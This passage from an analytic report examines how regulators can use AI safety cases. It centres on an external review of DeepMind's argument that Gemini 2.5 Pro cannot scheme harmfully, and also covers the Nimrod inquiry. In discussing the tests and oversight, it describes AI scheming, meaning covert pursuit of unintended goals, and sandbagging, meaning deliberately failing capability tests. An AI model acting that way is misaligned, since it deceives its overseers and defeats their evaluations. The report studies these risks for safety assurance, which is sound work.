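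A regulator should ask what share of planted flaws an auditor finds, and should treat a clean report as out of date once the company changes the model or its safeguards in any important way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the report list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions be withdrawn automatically when those conditions change.

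## Safety cases: the outside review of Google DeepMind's argument

An auditor can check more when the company has first written down why it thinks its system is safe. A safety case sets out those reasons as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear industry has written safety cases since the 1950s, and new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need one before they can go into service (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*, 2020).

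AI developers have started to write safety cases too. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A team from outside the company reviewed it in April 2026, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

### How the argument fits together

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The writer usually starts with one top claim and keeps splitting it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test result. Each split also needs a reason to think the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

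DeepMind's top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developers did not intend. The company was mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model pursues such goals covertly. As the reviewers describe it, the argument had two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people are using it.
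2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to attack one of the premises. DeepMind supported the second with tests. The part about stealth, slightly simplified, looks like this:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not have top human-level stealth |
| First smaller claim | The test tasks call for the kind of stealth that real scheming would need |
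| Its evidence | The design of the tasks |
| Second smaller claim | The model does worse on the tasks than people do |
| Its evidence | The scores of the model and of people who tried the same tasks |

### Raising and answering doubts

A specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case is called a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three kinds, and the DeepMind review contains examples of each:

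| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Companies have suffered disasters under ordinary oversight, which DeepMind assumed would prevent them |
| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | Few people took the stealth tests, and their scores were noisy |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | A model may fail a stealth test because it plans badly, not because it lacks stealth |

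DeepMind could answer the doubt about human scores by testing many more people. If people still did better than the model, that would refute the doubt; otherwise, DeepMind would have to change its argument or the system. A developer can also accept a minor doubt as a remaining risk if it assesses the risk and explains why the risk is acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used, the doubted claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported until the developer has done one of these things.

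This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also lets a critic block a safety case by raising a doubt that nobody can resolve. The reviewers complained, for example, that DeepMind had not proved that the model was not "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on the tests. The worry is reasonable, but probably no developer could supply such a proof.

### Who reviewed it and how

Six people carried out the review, each spending about one day a week on it for three months. They had experience in AI governance, machine learning, AI testing and safety engineering, though for some it was their first work on safety cases. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its top claim before they began, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents and saw none of the company's internal risk analysis.

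They took these steps:

1. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts.
2. The team checked its purpose, scope and definitions.
3. They drew up a model of the whole system, including the tools, memory, monitors and people around the AI model.
4. They worked out for themselves how the system might cause severe harm, to see what DeepMind's account had missed.
5. Two members each checked the logic of one half of the argument, then criticised each other's work.
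6. They weighed the test results and read the research that DeepMind had cited.
7. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not established its conclusion.

The members' combined notes from the first step already contained many of the team's eventual findings. A regulator could therefore get much of the benefit just by asking several people to read a safety case separately and then combining their notes. But the members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more problems on that first reading, so non-experts would probably miss many.

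The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe enough to deploy. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend this approach because a developer's staff tend to look for reasons to think their own product is safe. They compare the two sides to a defence lawyer and a prosecutor, whose opposite biases should roughly cancel out. They also mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

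A reviewer who looks for gaps in a safety case will nearly always find some, so the number of these gaps, or "defeaters", is a poor measure of danger. The review of DeepMind's safety case lists 20, and DeepMind had already raised ten of them itself. The reviewers also say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. If every AI developer's safety case would fail the same review, a regulator can learn little from that failure about whether DeepMind is worse than its competitors.

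The reviewers also had an interest in Assurance 2.0, because one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent it. The team concluded that the method worked well, but nobody has yet tested whether it separates good AI safety cases from bad ones.

### A claim wider than its argument

The reviewers' most basic objection was that DeepMind's top claim was much broader than its argument. The argument concerned severe harm through scheming, but the claim, read literally, also covered severe harm that a model causes by mistake or that a person causes by misusing it. DeepMind's summary called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which is weaker than "could not". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

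DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not test a claim without a threshold, so they set one at losses of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The scope of DeepMind's claim was also unclear. DeepMind said the case was for "internal deployment", which might mean use within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. DeepMind did not make clear whether the claim covered only the AI model or also the tools and memory that Google might connect to it. Most of the tests were run with few of these additions, and a model can often do more with better tools.

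The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind cited it in the model card, the document that describes the model and its testing, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is fair if DeepMind used it that way but harsh if it was a research exercise.

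The argument also applied for only a short time. DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, a period that ended well before the review appeared. Meanwhile, the company had strong commercial reasons to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, although it had argued that the model was safe because it lacked these abilities. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in advance which results or changes would invalidate the safety case.

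### Testing the two premises

For its first premise, DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do such damage. The company labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

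The outside review offered counterexamples in which faulty software caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

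The examples are not decisive. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both disasters were accidents, so DeepMind could answer by limiting its premise to deliberate harm. The reviewers only briefly mention a better example, the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion in 2008 because a trader had deliberately concealed unauthorised trades. DeepMind would have to argue that the trader was exceptionally skilled at hiding them, or that its own oversight is better than the bank's was. To support the second answer, it would need to describe that oversight in detail, which it had not done.

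DeepMind had acknowledged that AI models differ from employees in relevant ways. They work faster, they may produce more than anyone can review, and companies may have financial reasons to supervise them less. The reviewers objected that DeepMind listed these doubts without resolving them or explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

The second premise depended on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers thought two of the stealth tests provided real support. Another measured whether the model could sway people's decisions, which depends at least as much on persuasion as on stealth. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct awareness tests.

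Goldman's method for weighing agreement among experts shows how much the number of independent tests matters. If a model that lacks awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as one that has it, eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Three would multiply them by only 8.

The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that matters to a regulator, that the model lacks the abilities in real use. They also tried to quantify the strength of the evidence, which helped them think it through, but they did not find the resulting numbers useful.

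In one counter-case, the reviewers went further and argued that tests of a model's behaviour can never be enough for a highly dangerous system. Engineers of such systems typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. A developer would need about 3 billion clean tests to show this, by the same rule that requires 3,000 to establish a failure rate below one in a thousand. Other safety-critical industries therefore combine testing with further evidence, such as controls on design changes and proof that staff are competent. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to supply such evidence too. It would make carelessness less likely, but it would not show what an AI model can do.

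### "Or" and "and"

The reviewers also objected to the word "or" in DeepMind's second premise, under which the model is safe if it lacks stealth or lacks situational awareness. They recommended that DeepMind show it lacks both, because a model with only one of these abilities might still cause severe harm, for instance if its users had already given it the information it would otherwise have had to work out.

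This change would make the argument much harder to support. Suppose a regulator is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 80% sure that it lacks awareness. The probability that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. The probability that it lacks both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. DeepMind's "or" makes its second premise easier to support because the premise fails only if the model has both abilities. But this helps the argument only if the first premise, that harm requires both abilities, is true.

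The 96% figure also depends on the two judgements being independent. If the model did badly on purpose in both sets of tests, both judgements would be wrong.

### How sure can anyone be of the whole argument?

Most safety cases contain many claims that must all be true. If an argument has ten independent steps, all of them necessary, and each is 95% likely to hold, the probability that they all hold is

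0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

To be 95% sure of the whole argument, a regulator would have to be about 99.5% sure of each step. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found the same problem in a small part of a model safety case about cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each had to be about 99.3% certain for the part as a whole to reach 95%.

The example also shows why it is doubtful that the steps would fail independently. The developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. To do so, it must detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more. If the same overworked team does all three jobs, a delay in one makes delays in the others more likely.

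When steps depend on one another, multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer. A more cautious method adds up the doubts. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of failing, the doubts add up to 50%, so the whole argument is at least 50% likely to hold, however the steps are related. If the ten steps could fail only together, for a single shared reason, the argument would be 95% likely to hold, the same as any one step. The ten figures are therefore compatible with any answer from 50% to 95%.

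The figures for each step are also doubtful, because they usually come from someone's judgement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to make them more consistent by asking 50 simulated experts, all copies of one AI model, how likely various defeaters were to prove correct. The panel put seven of the eight defeaters at between 62% and 73%, and the answers changed little when the researchers repeated the exercise. But this consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example. In a separate trial on 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a public forecasting site, but those questions were about world events, not safety arguments.

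People who work with safety cases tend to distrust such numbers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Even the inventors of Assurance 2.0 recommend using the results mainly to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest parts.

A developer could also manipulate the result. Under either method, every uncertain step lowers the total, so a careful argument in ten steps can score worse than a vague one in two. If the developer merged the ten steps into two and called each 95% certain, the total would rise from 60% to 90% without any new evidence.

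Finally, a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad, so 60% confidence in the argument does not mean a 40% chance of danger. If the system turned out to be dangerous one time in ten when the argument fails, the probability of danger would be 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. That is still above the 2% limit in the earlier approval example, but the one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and a safety case does not normally supply it.

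### The Nimrod warning

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. The Review found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

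Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks open or not properly dealt with, including the fatal one. Very few people at the aircraft's home base knew that the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general, saying that consultants made them too long, partly to justify their fees, and that auditors checked whether people had followed the process instead of whether the argument was any good.

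An official with no engineering training could have asked how many of the Nimrod's risks remained open, and the answer should have stopped the approval. But the same official could not have spotted a danger that the safety case wrongly listed as dealt with.

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were "invaluable" if used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the MAA, Britain's military aviation regulator.

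### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that a new name or better habits would be enough. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people wanted the United States to require safety cases for offshore drilling. She argued against this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and later summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

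Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Leveson thinks reviewers have the same bias because they start from the author's argument and follow its reasoning. She would prefer detailed rules based on past accidents, which is how regulators oversee civil aviation.

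Leveson also thinks safety cases require too much of regulators, who cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might make. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted the companies' probability calculations. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

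Good reviews also need many staff. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. AI regulators could face a similar shortage. If six companies each released four models a year and wrote three safety cases for each model, a regulator would have 72 cases to review each year. The DeepMind review took four person-months. At that rate, the regulator would need 24 full-time experts, even with only one round of questions.

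Some of Leveson's evidence is weak. Peter Wilkinson, in a review of her paper, noted its "bold statement" that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and Leveson herself has warned against using national accident rates to compare ways of regulating safety. On the mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the people who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it. That is a fair challenge to the idea that safety cases are unusually prone to bias, though it assumes aviation assessors are free of it.

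Habli and colleagues, who study safety cases at the University of York, reject some of the criticisms, such as that companies write safety cases only when a system is finished. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry and that the evidence for the benefits of safety cases is poor. They point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work either, because this is very hard to measure. The obstacles for safety cases include a shortage of public examples and controlled studies. They think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

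Detailed rules like Leveson's, the main alternative to safety cases, are weaker for AI than for aviation, where they draw on decades of accidents and on designs that change slowly. AI regulators have little such history, and a rule that names a particular test may be out of date within a year. With a safety case, the developer at least has to explain why its tests are enough for the current model.

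### What a regulator gains

A regulator who knows little about AI can still use a safety case to ask exact questions. The reviewers' recommendations to developers contain most of the ones below:

| Question for the developer | What a non-expert can judge |
|---|---|
| Which decision does this argument support? | Whether the answer is clear |
| Which version of the model does it cover, with which tools and users? | Whether this matches what the company is deploying |
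| What counts as severe harm? | Whether the threshold is acceptable, which is partly a political choice |
| Which doubts remain, and who accepted the risk? | Whether each doubt has an answer and a responsible person, but not whether the answer is right |
| What would make the argument invalid? | Whether any of those things has happened, if the developer describes them precisely |
| Why do these tests measure the danger in question? | Very little without expert help |

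The reviewers found serious faults in DeepMind's safety case using only the first few of these questions. They said that if they had been working closely with the company, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information before spending months on the rest. A regulator with the power to refuse approval could send a case back in the same way.

The record of doubts can also help a court later. If a developer accepts a risk in writing and the harm then occurs, the court can see who knew about the risk and what reason they gave for accepting it. Companies may record fewer doubts for this reason, so a regulator should be suspicious of a safety case that has none. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing ten doubts about its own argument, and if a regulator punished it for them, safety cases would soon become less candid.

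A company that knows the questions can also prepare answers that satisfy a non-expert. It can reply confidently to every objection, or narrow its claim until the evidence supports it. For example, DeepMind could answer the objection to its top claim by adding the words "through scheming". The safety case would then be more accurate, but it would not address severe harm that the model might cause by mistake. A regulator therefore has to keep a separate list of dangers and check it for any that no safety case covers.

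The regulator needs experts to judge the answers themselves, but it can use the structure of the argument to decide what they should examine first. DeepMind's first premise depends on the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. If that claim fails, better test scores will not repair the argument, so it makes sense to examine the oversight before spending months on the tests.
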